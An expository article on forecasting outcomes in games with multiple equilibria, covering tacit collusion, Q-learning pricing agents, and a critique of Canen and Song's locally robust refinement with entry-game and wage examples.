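# Predicting the outcomes of AI pricing and trading agents when the choice among equilibria is unknown

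## Why a game with several equilibria gives no single prediction

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use it for markets with few sellers, where each firm's best price depends on its rivals' prices. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. To forecast how a merger, a tax or a change of pricing software will affect a market, economists usually model the market as a game, find the equilibrium under the new conditions, and use its prices as the forecast.

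When a game has more than one equilibrium, which is common, solving it gives the economist a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities for them. *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* (Canen and Song, 2021) proposes a partial remedy. Among the parameter values that fit the data equally well, it keeps those whose predictions change least when the assumed choice of equilibrium is slightly wrong. Sellers and traders have begun to let learning software make decisions for them. Researchers can run these agents repeatedly in simulation and observe the results, so they can check a robustness test against outcomes far more easily than they could with firms run by people.

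### One game, two opposite outcomes

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

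Repetition changes this, provided the players do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, both defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and an interest rate of 5% per round corresponds to a δ of about 0.95. Now suppose both players follow a rule called grim trigger, under which they cooperate until either player defects and then defect forever.

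Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides, work out when this threat is strong enough. A player who keeps cooperating receives 3 in every round, worth 3/(1−δ) in total. A player who defects now receives 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Defecting therefore gains 2 today and loses 2 in each round afterwards, and the loss is at least as large as the gain when

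$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 2, \quad\text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A threat counts only if the players would carry it out. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Game Theory* (2004), check this for payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, which give the same threshold. Once someone has defected, a player who returns to cooperation alone only loses by it, so both players would carry out the punishment. The scheme fails if each player punishes only the other's defections and never its own, because a player who has just defected is then supposed to cooperate while the other punishes, and would do better to keep defecting. Players must be more patient for shorter punishments to work. In Slantchev's game, one round of retaliation never deters defection, and two rounds deter it only when δ is at least about 0.62.

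Greater patience adds cooperative equilibria to the game, but the bad outcome of permanent defection is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.99, just as it is at δ = 0.1. If one player is going to defect in every round no matter what, the other's best reply is to defect in every round too.

The same arithmetic applies to prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers two firms that sell an identical product at the same unit cost. If they compete for a single period, they drive the price down to cost. If they compete repeatedly, each can hold a high price and take half of the joint profit, on the understanding that any undercutting ends the arrangement for good. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards, so holding the high price is at least as profitable when δ is at least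 1/2. With n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so a third firm raises it to about 0.67.

Economists call it tacit collusion when firms hold prices above the competitive level without an agreement. "Supra-competitive price" is a looser term for any price above the one-shot equilibrium price, whatever sustains it. The difference matters a good deal when software sets the price. Above the threshold, two firms in this model can sustain any price from cost up to the monopoly price, a range so wide that it is little use as a forecast. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that economists can derive from theory which equilibria are possible in an industry, but not yet which of them will emerge.

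### What past data can and cannot settle

A counterfactual prediction is a forecast of what would happen under a policy or condition not yet observed. In a game with several equilibria, the prediction depends on a selection rule, which economists often write as G. This rule gives the probability that players end up in each equilibrium, and the payoffs do not determine it. The rule need not reflect anyone's decision. It represents whatever leads a market to one equilibrium rather than another, such as habit, history or the order in which firms moved.

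Suppose many local markets each have two sellers with the same unit cost, c, and buyers who will pay at most 10. In some markets the sellers collude and charge 10. In the rest they compete, and the price equals c. An analyst knows only that the average price across all markets is 8, and wants to predict the average after a tax of 1 per unit. Sellers in competitive markets would pass the tax on in full.

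| Unit cost | Share of markets that collude | Average price now | Average price after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 8 | 9.00 |
| 6 | one half | 8 | 8.50 |
| 4 | two thirds | 8 | 8.33 |

Every row of the table fits the data perfectly. The identified set is the set of all parameter values that fit the data equally well under the model, and here it contains every cost up to 8. Cost is a nuisance parameter, meaning that we need it to make the prediction but are not interested in it for its own sake. The table understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the tax does not change the share of colluding markets. Without that assumption, a cost of 6 is compatible with any average from 7 to 10 after the tax.

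Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, distinguish four sources of uncertainty that combine in such a forecast. There may be several equilibria for given parameter values. The analyst does not observe some influences on profit, so even a single equilibrium yields only probabilities. The parameters themselves may be known only up to an identified set. Finally, the sample is finite. More data of the same kind reduces only the uncertainty from the finite sample, so an economist with records from a million such markets would still face the problem shown in the table above.

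Better data would help somewhat. If the analyst could see each market's price and found half of them at 10 and half at 6, they could rule out the first and third rows and would know the selection rule before the tax. They still wouldn't know the rule after the tax. Lee and Pakes (2009), in *Multiple Equilibria and Selection by Learning in an Applied Setting*, give two reasons why it may remain unknown. If the change creates conditions nobody has seen before, past behaviour doesn't show which equilibrium firms choose under them. If the conditions are familiar, the change may still have altered how firms arrive at an equilibrium. For example, a tax that makes every seller reprice on the same day could break a shared understanding about prices, or create one. Lee and Pakes add that the right selection rule probably depends on historical events the researcher doesn't know about.

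Most applied work handles this by assuming that a policy does not change the selection rule. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, give a precise version of the assumption, which is that wherever the policy leaves the set of possible equilibrium actions unchanged, it also leaves the selection rule unchanged. If the prediction changed while the equilibria stayed the same, the cause would have to lie outside the game. They point out that economists make the same assumption whenever they select, for example, the equilibrium most profitable to one firm both before and after the policy. They call the condition "not innocuous" but reasonable for small policy changes.

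Assuming that the selection rule stays fixed seems fair for a tax of a few percent, but much less so for a change of pricing software. Replacing one algorithm with another can change how the sellers arrive at an equilibrium while leaving costs, demand and the list of equilibria in the pricing game unchanged. An analyst who holds the selection rule fixed is then assuming that the new software has no effect on which equilibrium the sellers reach.

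The alternative is to model how players reach an equilibrium. *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games* (Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues, 2014) recommends this for firms in general, by specifying how players learn and using that process to determine which equilibrium they reach. Economists have to guess how human managers learn, whereas a software agent's learning process has been written down by its developers.

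### Agents that learn from their own payoffs

The method that researchers have studied most in simulated pricing is Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action, its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After taking action a in state s, receiving payoff r and arriving in state s′, it revises that one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \delta \max_b Q(s',b)\right].$$

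The bracket holds the new evidence, which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards it, and δ is again the discount factor. The state is the information the agent conditions on, such as last period's prices for a pricing agent. An agent without memory has a single state, so the state drops out of the formula. Such an agent cannot carry out a threat because it cannot react to what a rival did.

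An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest could miss a better one, so programmers add exploration, meaning that the agent sometimes tries other actions. In the most common scheme, ε-greedy, the agent takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all its actions, including the top-rated one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-rated action about once in twenty rounds.

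Suppose two memoryless agents play the prisoner's dilemma above, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Both rate defection at 10 and cooperation at 30, the value of earning 3 every round at that discount factor. Without exploration they cooperate forever, because each round confirms the estimate of 30 and neither agent tries defection, so the estimate of 10 is never revised. A state that the learning process never leaves without exploration is called an absorbing state. If one agent defects by chance, it earns 5, the bracket comes to 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, and its estimate for defection rises from 10 to 12.2. Although defecting was more profitable, the agent goes straight back to cooperating because 12.2 is still below 30. If nothing else changed in the meantime, it would need 23 such defections before it rated defection above cooperation, which would take several hundred rounds at ε = 0.1.

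No threat of punishment sustains these two agents' cooperation, and it is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by switching to permanent defection. Xu and Zhao (2024) make the general point in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that the absorbing states of Q-learning need not be equilibria. A forecaster who lists the equilibria and chooses among them can therefore miss the outcome the software settles on.

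Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a Q-learning agent's estimates converge to the true long-run values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Their proof covers one agent in a world whose rules stay fixed. When a second agent is also learning, the payoff to a given action changes as that agent changes its behaviour, so the theorem no longer applies.

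### Robust against which disturbance?

When a game has too many possible outcomes, economists have often turned to robustness, which means perturbing something slightly and trusting the outcome or prediction that survives. They have perturbed at least three different things, and a single game can show how much these approaches differ. The example here is again the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.6 and only permanent cooperation and permanent defection considered.

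An analyst can vary the assumed rule for selecting an equilibrium. If players cooperate with probability q, the predicted average payoff per round is 1 + 2q, so an error of 0.1 in q moves the prediction by 0.2. The error changes the forecast but not the players' behaviour. Canen and Song's locally robust refinement minimises the size of this change in the forecast.

Another test is to change the players' payoffs, or what they know about them. Raising a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 5.1 raises the threshold for cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.51. At δ = 0.6 both equilibria remain, so this test does not rule out either one. Jackson and colleagues make a much larger change, from 5 to 10, which raises the threshold to 7/9. Players with δ = 0.6 can then no longer sustain cooperation by threatening permanent defection, while permanent defection itself remains an equilibrium.

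Game theorists studied this kind of disturbance long before anyone simulated pricing software. From the mid-1960s on, they developed refinements, criteria for rejecting some equilibria as unreasonable, for instance because they rest on threats that a player would not carry out. In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (1987, published as a journal article in 1988), Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine asked whether such a rejection survives a small error in the model. They call an equilibrium strict if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others, and near strict if it is the limit of strict equilibria in games ever closer to the original. They found that every equilibrium without randomisation is near strict in finite games where all players choose their strategies at once, if "close" means slightly different payoffs. The one-line proof adds a tiny bonus to everyone's payoff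 at the equilibrium outcome.

In one example of a game played in sequence, player 1 avoids a move for fear of a reply that player 2 would never want to make. Small changes in the payoffs cannot justify this equilibrium, but a small doubt about them can. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the payoffs are quite different, and only player 1 knows whether they are. If player 1 then makes the unexpected move, player 2 can infer that the payoffs are the unlikely ones, which make the reply sensible. If players can have private information only about their own payoffs, some equilibria again cannot be justified. So even when the only disturbance is doubt about payoffs, whether an equilibrium survives depends on which games count as nearby.

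A later result is more restrictive. According to *A structure theorem for rationalizability with application to robust predictions of refinements* (2007), a refinement's only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy, meaning every strategy a player could defend by some chain of beliefs about rational opponents. Those predictions could be made without the refinement. The result concerns changes in what players believe about the game and each other, and it does not rule out other useful tests. But it suggests some caution about any method that is meant to give a sharp prediction from robustness alone.

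Finally, one can disturb the agents' behaviour while they learn, through exploration or other persistent noise, and check whether they return to an outcome after leaving it and how often they drift to another. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) distinguishes this stability from the usual measure of algorithmic collusion, the probability that agents have converged to high prices by the time learning has effectively stopped. Agents can reach collusion often and still lose it easily. Xu and Zhao use a long-run version of stability, called stochastic stability, which identifies the states that agents still visit when exploration becomes vanishingly rare. They note that the form of the noise also matters, since exploration that makes badly rated actions much rarer than slightly inferior ones can favour cooperation, whereas ε-greedy exploration favours defection.

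Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. In the tax example, if unit cost were 9.90, the average price would lie between 9.90 and 10 under any selection rule, so a prediction of today's average price would be extremely robust to errors in G. That robustness comes entirely from the two equilibria having nearly the same price, so it doesn't help predict which of them a pair of learning agents would reach, how long they would stay there, or whether they would settle at an equilibrium at all.

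## Firms deciding whether to enter a market: the locally robust refinement

Canen and Song illustrate their method with the market-entry game, a standard example of multiple equilibria in applied economics. Two firms, say two airlines considering the same route, decide at the same time whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing. A firm that enters alone earns a − e, where a, the intercept, is the general profitability of the market and e is the firm's cost shock, which both firms know but the economist does not observe. If both firms enter, competition lowers each firm's profit below a − e. Economists call this negative change the interaction effect.

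With an intercept of 0.5 and an interaction effect of −1, a firm earns 0.5 − e alone and −0.5 − e against a rival. If its shock e is below −0.5, an unusually low cost, it profits whether or not the rival enters. If e is above 0.5, it never profits. In between, it profits only if the rival stays out. The table shows who enters in equilibrium for each combination of costs.

| | Firm 2: low cost | Firm 2: middling cost | Firm 2: high cost |
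|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: low cost | both | firm 1 | firm 1 |
| Firm 1: middling cost | firm 2 | firm 1 or firm 2, not both | firm 1 |
| Firm 1: high cost | firm 2 | firm 2 | neither |

In eight of the nine cells, the costs determine which firms enter. In the middle cell, each firm would make money if it entered alone but lose money if both entered, so there are two equilibria, one where only firm 1 enters and one where only firm 2 does. We call markets in this cell ambiguous.

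The middle cell also has a third equilibrium, in which both firms randomise, but Canen and Song leave it out. Kline and Tamer prefer to allow for randomisation, partly because some entry games have no equilibrium without it. Their example is an odd number of firms arranged in a circle, where each firm can profit if and only if the next one stays out.

### What entry records leave open

Suppose an economist has records of which firms entered which markets. When only firm 1 entered a market, the economist can't tell from the records whether firm 2's costs were too high or whether firm 2 could have profitably entered in firm 1's place. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey, credits Tamer (2003) and Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) with showing how to learn about profits from these records without assuming a rule for which equilibrium is selected. However, many parameter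 values usually fit the records.

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each firm's cost shock e is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a firm that enters alone earns 1 − e, so an empty market is always worth entering. Competition reduces firm 1's profit by b₁ and firm 2's by b₂. In the records, both firms entered in 25% of markets, and each entered alone in 37.5%. Here are three of the many explanations.

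| Firm 1's loss from competition (b₁) | Firm 2's loss from competition (b₂) | Share of ambiguous markets that go to firm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.375 | all |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | half |
| 0.375 | 0.600 | none |

All three reproduce the records exactly. Both firms enter in a share (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) of markets, which must equal 0.25, so a larger loss for firm 1 requires a smaller one for firm 2. The selection rule can offset the resulting change in how often each firm enters alone until it reaches "all" or "none", so the admissible pairs form an arc between the first row and the last. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) uses an entry game of this kind, with the same arc-shaped identified set.

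An identified set can also be empty, in which case the data contradict the model and the economist should reject it, as *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) points out. More often in practice, the set is too large to be useful, and Canen and Song address this problem.

### How sensitive is a prediction to the selection rule?

Canen and Song compare the members of the identified set using a measure of how much a prediction depends on the selection rule. They build this measure from the average outcome and a distance between selection rules.

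Let w stand for everything that determines profits in a market, including the cost shocks, and let η be a label for the equilibrium that the firms play. The outcome ρ(w, η) is whatever the economist wants to predict. Here it is 1 if firm 1 enters and 0 if it stays out. The predicted average outcome under a selection rule G is

$$A(G) = E_w\Big[\sum_{\eta} G(\eta \mid w)\,\rho(w,\eta)\Big],$$

where E_w is the average over markets as they would be after the policy. The model's parameters affect this average through ρ, because they determine which equilibria exist in which markets.

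The distance says how far apart two selection rules are. Canen and Song measure every rule against a uniform weight, which treats the equilibrium labels equally. With two labels, let g be twice the probability that the rule gives each one, so that g equals 1 for both labels when the rule is an even coin toss. The distance between G and an alternative rule G′ is then

$$\delta(G',G) = \sqrt{E\big[(g'-g)^2\big]},$$

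where E averages over markets and, within each market, evenly over the labels. The sensitivity S is the largest change in the predicted average outcome per unit of distance:

$$S = \max_{G'} \frac{|A(G') - A(G)|}{\delta(G',G)}.$$

In the first game, the intercept is 0.5 and the interaction effect is −1. Suppose the two cost shocks are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each firm then has a middling cost with probability 0.383, so 14.7% of markets are ambiguous. If firm 1's chance of getting an ambiguous market rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the predicted share of markets it enters rises by 0.1 × 0.147, or 0.0147. In the ambiguous markets, g moves from 1 to 1.2 for one equilibrium and from 1 to 0.8 for the other, which gives a distance of 0.2 × √0.147, or 0.0766. The ratio of the change in predicted share to this distance is 0.19. If firm 1's chance rose to 0.7 instead, both numbers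 would double and the ratio would still be 0.19.

No other change in the rule gives a higher ratio. Changing the rule in markets with only one equilibrium adds distance without moving the prediction, since every label then leads to the same outcome. Canen and Song's central theorem gives the maximum for any such model:

$$S^2 = E_w\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\eta}\,\rho(w,\eta)\big].$$

S² is the variance of the outcome across a market's equilibria, with equal weight on each label, averaged over markets. In the entry game, this variance is zero in a market with one equilibrium and ¼ in an ambiguous market, where the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal weight. S² is therefore a quarter of the probability that a market is ambiguous.

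Canen and Song's formulas for the two firms' entry decisions contain a slip. Both use the same index η in ambiguous markets, so the firms would either both enter or both stay out, and neither outcome is an equilibrium there. The second formula should use 1 − η instead. Because η and 1 − η have the same variance, the slip does not affect the result.

### The proof, and why the size of the disturbance drops out

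The proof is short. Write h = g′ − g for the difference between the two rules. The change in the prediction is the average of the outcome times this difference:

$$A(G') - A(G) = E[\rho\,h].$$

Within any one market, the probabilities of each rule add up to one, so whatever G′ adds to some equilibria it takes from others, and h averages to zero. Subtracting a constant from the outcome in that market therefore makes no difference. Let the constant be the market's average outcome under equal weights, written ρ̄(w). Then

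$$E[\rho\,h] = E[(\rho - \bar\rho)\,h] \;\le\; \sqrt{E[(\rho-\bar\rho)^2]}\;\sqrt{E[h^2]}.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average product of any two quantities can be. The last factor is the distance between the rules, and dividing by it leaves a ratio no larger than the square root of E[(ρ − ρ̄)²], where E[(ρ − ρ̄)²] is the average variance in the theorem. The same limit applies if the prediction falls.

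An alternative rule reaches the limit when h is proportional to ρ − ρ̄, because the inequality then becomes an equality. Such a rule shifts probability towards the equilibria with above-average outcomes, and shifts more the further above average they are. The argument assumes that G gives every equilibrium some chance, because no alternative could lower a probability that is already zero.

The answer depends on neither the starting rule nor the size of the disturbance, because the average outcome is linear in G. Doubling h doubles both the change in the prediction and the distance, so their ratio stays the same, and it is the same from any starting rule. Although the refinement is called "locally" robust, in this set-up a value that minimises sensitivity to small errors in the rule also minimises it for large ones. Linearity also lets the economist compute S without knowing G or searching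 over the infinitely many possible rules. The argument would not carry over to outcomes that are not linear in G, such as the median price across markets.

The economist uses the uniform weight only to measure sensitivity and need not believe that all equilibria are equally likely. In the entry game, a different fixed weight would multiply S² by the same constant for every parameter value, so it would not change which values have the lowest sensitivity. With three or more equilibria, the choice of weight could change how parameter values rank by sensitivity.

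### The method selects parameter values, not equilibria

Canen and Song divide the parameters into β, which the economist wants to learn about, and nuisance parameters γ. In their entry game, β contains the interaction effects and γ determines the intercepts. For each admissible β, they keep the values of γ that are admissible with it and whose S² is the smallest or within a small tolerance κ of the smallest. The remaining pairs of β and γ are the locally robust refinement.

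The refinement narrows the set of profit functions that the economist is willing to use for the forecast, but it does not rule out any equilibrium of the game. It does not favour firm 1's entry over firm 2's, as an older refinement in game theory might. Each admissible β keeps at least one γ, so the range of β stays the same. The refinement narrows the range of quantities that depend on both β and γ, such as the effect of a policy on entry.

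Suppose a government plans to subsidise entry. The economist knows that the interaction effect is −1 but not how much the subsidy will raise profits, so the common intercept could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 afterwards. Both firms would enter in about 10% of markets if the intercept were 0.5 and 71% if it were 2. This range reflects uncertainty about the market after the subsidy; one set of past records could not fit both values. The table also includes an intercept of −1 for comparison.

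| | Intercept −1 | Intercept 0.5 | Intercept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms enter | 0.1% | 9.5% | 70.8% |
| One firm enters | 29.2% | 81.0% | 29.2% |
| Neither enters | 70.8% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Ambiguous markets | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity S | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Firm 1's chance of entry, under any selection rule | 14% to 16% | 43% to 57% | 84% to 86% |

Between 0.5 and 2, S falls steadily as the intercept rises, so the method keeps 2. With a tolerance of κ = 0.0025, a value Canen and Song suggest in an April 2020 draft, it would keep intercepts from about 1.83 upwards. At an intercept of 2, most firms would profit from entering even against a rival, so few markets are ambiguous. If the intercept really is 2, the forecast of firm 1's entry will therefore be accurate to within about two percentage points, whatever the selection rule.

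But a forecast's low sensitivity is not evidence that the intercept is 2. The economist began with no idea whether two firms would enter a tenth of the markets or most of them, and the refinement selects most of them only because that forecast is less sensitive. Sensitivity can be just as low when few firms enter. The first column shows that an intercept of −1 has exactly the same sensitivity as 2, because almost no firm would then enter under any circumstances. If the policy were a tax of uncertain size instead of a subsidy, and the intercept could lie anywhere from −1 to 2, the refinement would keep both ends and drop the middle. The economist would then have one forecast in which 71% of markets attract two firms and another in which 71% attract none.

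Something similar happens with the arc of explanations described earlier. Suppose the economist wants to predict how often firm 1 would enter if new software changed only the selection rule. Both losses from competition are then nuisance parameters. The share of markets that are ambiguous is b₁ × b₂, which is 25% in the middle of the arc and 22.5% at either end, so the refinement keeps only the ends. A tolerance of 0.0025 is still too small to bring back the middle. Firm 1's predicted chance of entry runs from 40% to 62.5% at one end and from 62.5% to 85% at the other. Together these cover the same range as the whole identified set, 40% to 85%, so the refinement doesn't reduce the economist's overall uncertainty, even though the forecasts it keeps are slightly less sensitive to the selection rule than those it drops.

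Another difficulty is that the ends of the arc fit the records only if every ambiguous market went to the same firm, whereas the theorem assumes that each equilibrium has some chance of being played. The two are consistent if the new software changes the rule for choosing among equilibria, but an economist who finds such an extreme history implausible would have reason to prefer the middle of the arc, which the refinement drops.

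### Predicting how many firms enter, or which ones

The sensitivity also depends on what the economist wants to predict. The refinement can help forecast which firms enter, but not how many. An ambiguous market has exactly one entrant in either equilibrium, so the variance in the number of firms across equilibria is zero. S is therefore zero for every parameter value, and the refinement keeps the entire identified set. In the subsidy example, intercepts of 0.5 and 2 would tie, although they imply very different numbers of two-firm markets.

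The same contrast between the two kinds of forecast appears when firms can enter and leave repeatedly. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) studies such a market and computes the effect of a subsidy under each equilibrium that could follow it. Among the stable equilibria, the predicted change in the share of time with two firms in the market was the same under every selection rule in at least 90% of cases. These equilibria typically come in pairs that differ only in which firm plays which role, so any forecast that treats the firms alike is the same for both. The prediction of which firm served the market was very sensitive to the choice of equilibrium. An economist interested only in competition could often avoid the selection problem by forecasting the number of firms, provided the unstable equilibria do not arise.

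Canen and Song accept that the refined set changes with the question. They cite Aguirregabiria and Mira's (2010) view that the best model depends on the policy one wants to predict. That seems reasonable for a forecasting tool, but it means an economist who predicts two outcomes of the same policy may use incompatible parameter values for them.

### Estimating the refined set from a finite sample

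With real data, the economist has to estimate the identified set. Canen and Song work with models that imply moment inequalities, which require that certain averages not exceed zero at the true parameter values. In the entry game, for example, firm 1 must be alone in the market at least as often as the cost shocks make it the only possible entrant, and at most as often as they allow an equilibrium in which it is alone.

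For each candidate pair (β, γ), the procedure adds up the amounts by which the sample averages violate these inequalities, each measured in standard deviations. Some violations will occur by chance even at the true values. To estimate how large these tend to be, the procedure uses the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the original one with replacement and recalculating the total each time. It rejects any candidate whose total is too large to be due to chance. The refinement also requires the candidate's estimated S² to be close to the lowest among the values of γ that go with the same β. Canen and Song prove that, if the true values are in the refined set, the resulting 95% confidence region contains them at least 95% of the time as the sample grows.

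They tested the procedure on simulated data with a known treatment effect. Each of two designs had 500 runs with 500 observations per run. The table gives the average length of the 95% confidence interval for the effect. The first column is for a conservative version of the bootstrap, and the second is for a sharper version based on Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2014). For the refined set, both versions gave the same lengths.

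| | Identified set, conservative | Identified set, sharper | Refined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 1.040 | 0.923 | 0.666 |
| Second design | 1.637 | 1.477 | 1.157 |

The refined interval is 36% shorter than the conservative interval in the first design and 29% shorter in the second. It is 28% and 22% shorter than the sharper version, which is the fairer comparison because it requires no extra assumption about which parameter values are true. The refined intervals contained the true effect in 95% of runs in the first design and in all runs in the second. Intervals for the whole identified set contained it in at least 99.6% of runs. Canen and Song also looked at the worst value within each confidence set. On average, it differed from the true effect by 0.521 with the refinement and 0.895 without it in the first design, and by 1.012 and 1.492 in the second.

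The April 2020 draft shows more directly where the extra precision comes from. Its simulations use incomes that are known exactly only up to a threshold. In one design, raising the sample from 200 to 1,000 observations shortened the ordinary interval by less than 2%, from 1.499 to 1.476, because almost all of the uncertainty came from the incomes above the threshold. The refined interval shrank from 0.588 to 0.276, a factor of 2.1. When the data determine a single value, a fivefold larger sample should shrink the interval by a factor of about 2.2. The refinement had therefore narrowed the set of candidates so much that almost all of the remaining uncertainty was sampling error.

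In the same draft, Canen and Song test whether the refined forecasts are more stable by trying four settings of the rule that fills in the missing incomes. The average forecast ranged from −0.91 to −0.81 with the refinement, and from −1.41 to −1.21 without it. The refinement halved the range, which confirms that it stabilizes the forecasts as intended. The test doesn't show whether the steadier forecasts are also more accurate.

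The published version includes a harder test, in which the true parameter values lie outside the refined set. Canen and Song fixed those true values, drew 1,000 combinations of parameter values from the refined set and 1,000 from the identified set, and compared the average outcome implied by each draw with the true one. The average outcome in this test is a weighted mixture of a linear and a logarithmic formula. They ran the comparison with the true weight of one half and again with a wrong weight of one quarter.

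A refined set that excludes the truth can still give smaller errors on average, so this kind of test is weak evidence of whether the refinement's assumption is correct. Suppose the true effect is 0 and the identified set runs from −1 to 1. Values drawn evenly from the identified set miss by 0.5 on average. Values drawn evenly from a refined set between 0.2 and 0.4 miss by only 0.3, although none of them is right. If the refined set ran from 0.7 to 0.9 instead, the average miss would be 0.8. The result depends on where the refined set lies relative to the truth, which the economist does not know when working with real data.

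### The effect of college on wages

Canen and Song's application to real data involves top-coded incomes, with no players or equilibria. Surveys often protect the privacy of high earners by top-coding, which means reporting only that an income exceeds some threshold. Not knowing how far an income exceeds the threshold leaves the model incomplete in the same way as not knowing which equilibrium is chosen, and the theorem applies to both.

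Canen and Song used data from the 2000 Current Population Survey, a survey of American households, on 5,816 white workers aged 20 to 24, of whom 826 had a college degree. They hid the top 5% or 10% of wages and assumed only that no hidden wage was above $100 million. They estimated the average effect of a college degree on wages. These are the 95% confidence intervals, in the units of their wage measure.

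| Wages hidden | Identified set | Refined set |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.023 to 0.245 | 0.034 to 0.110 |
| Top 10% | 0 to 0.245 | 0 to 0.091 |

With 5% of wages hidden, the refined range is about a third as wide as the unrefined one. Nearly all of the reduction is at the top, where the limit falls from 0.245 to 0.110. Canen and Song's formula for top-coded data suggests why. In that formula, S² is proportional to the probability that a wage lies above the threshold, multiplied by the squared width of the gap in which it could lie. Minimising S² therefore favours parameter values under which few people earn very high wages. If college graduates are more likely than others to earn such wages, it also favours a small effect of college. An economist who suspected that the benefit of a degree was concentrated among high earners would not want to favour a small effect by default.

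The second row is odder. Hiding more wages removes information, so any effect compatible with the fuller records should also be compatible with the poorer ones. The intervals for the identified set behave this way, widening to include zero when the share of hidden wages rises from 5% to 10%. The refined interval also extends down to zero, but its upper limit falls from 0.110 to 0.091, so it no longer includes an effect of 0.10. Losing data cannot be evidence against that effect. The exclusion comes from the criterion, which selects different values when more wages are missing.

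### The assumption behind the narrower range

Canen and Song use the name LRR Hypothesis, after the initials of the method, for the assumption that the true parameter values belong to the refined set. They state that only the identified set conveys the information in the data about the parameters. Within the model, the hypothesis cannot be tested against the data, because the values it excludes fit just as well as those it keeps. If it is false, 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed, and a larger sample may only produce a narrower interval around a wrong value.

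When an identified set is too large to be useful, economists usually narrow it by fixing some parameters at conventional values or assuming a convenient selection rule. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran (2006), for instance, assume that players end up in either the best or the worst equilibrium for everyone, with an unknown probability of each. Canen and Song defend their refinement by arguing that such restrictions are often weakly motivated, and that researchers should first report everything the data allow and then state openly which criterion they use to narrow it down. They propose robustness as the criterion because researchers are often least sure about the selection rule and, they argue, a forecast that depends heavily on it cannot be reliable.

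The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, because an economist who reports both ranges and names the hypothesis is more transparent than one who picks an equilibrium without saying so, and readers who reject the hypothesis can still use the wider range. Kline and Tamer take only the first step and carry the whole set of parameter values through to the forecast.

The second half is weaker because it moves from how reliable a forecast is at given parameter values to which values to use. A forecast at an intercept of 2 is reliable only if the true intercept is close to 2. Suppose the subsidy raises the intercept only to 0.5. The refined forecast of firm 1's entry would be about 85%, but the true figure would lie between 43% and 57%. The error would be at least 27 percentage points, whereas not knowing the selection rule would have caused an error of at most 15 points if the economist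 had used the right intercept.

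## Airline entry and online auctions: predicting without choosing an equilibrium

The locally robust refinement narrows a forecast by choosing among parameter values that fit the data equally well. An economist who distrusts that choice can skip estimating the parameters, report every forecast the model allows, use another principle to choose one forecast, or stop assuming the players are in equilibrium.

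### Extrapolating from similar markets

Labour economists often forecast with decomposition methods, which carry an observed relationship over to new conditions. Suppose a law limits entry on some airline routes and the government plans to repeal it. The economist finds routes that the law doesn't cover but that are otherwise similar, sees how often an airline serves them, and predicts the same rate for the routes that the repeal will free. If X stands for a market's observed characteristics, f(X) for those characteristics after the policy, and m(x) for the average outcome in past markets with characteristics x, the decomposition-based prediction is

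$$E\big[m(f(X))\big].$$

This requires no profit function and no list of equilibria. Firms react to one another, so an old pattern may no longer hold once the policy changes their incentives. Canen and Song prove that the prediction still equals the one from the full game under three conditions.

The policy must change only parts of payoffs that all players observe, such as a tax or a law. If it changed costs that each firm keeps private, rivals would revise their beliefs about those costs and might behave differently even where the economist sees no difference. The policy must also keep every market within the range of characteristics found in the data, and it must satisfy the assumption from the first section that the selection rule changes only where the set of equilibrium actions changes.

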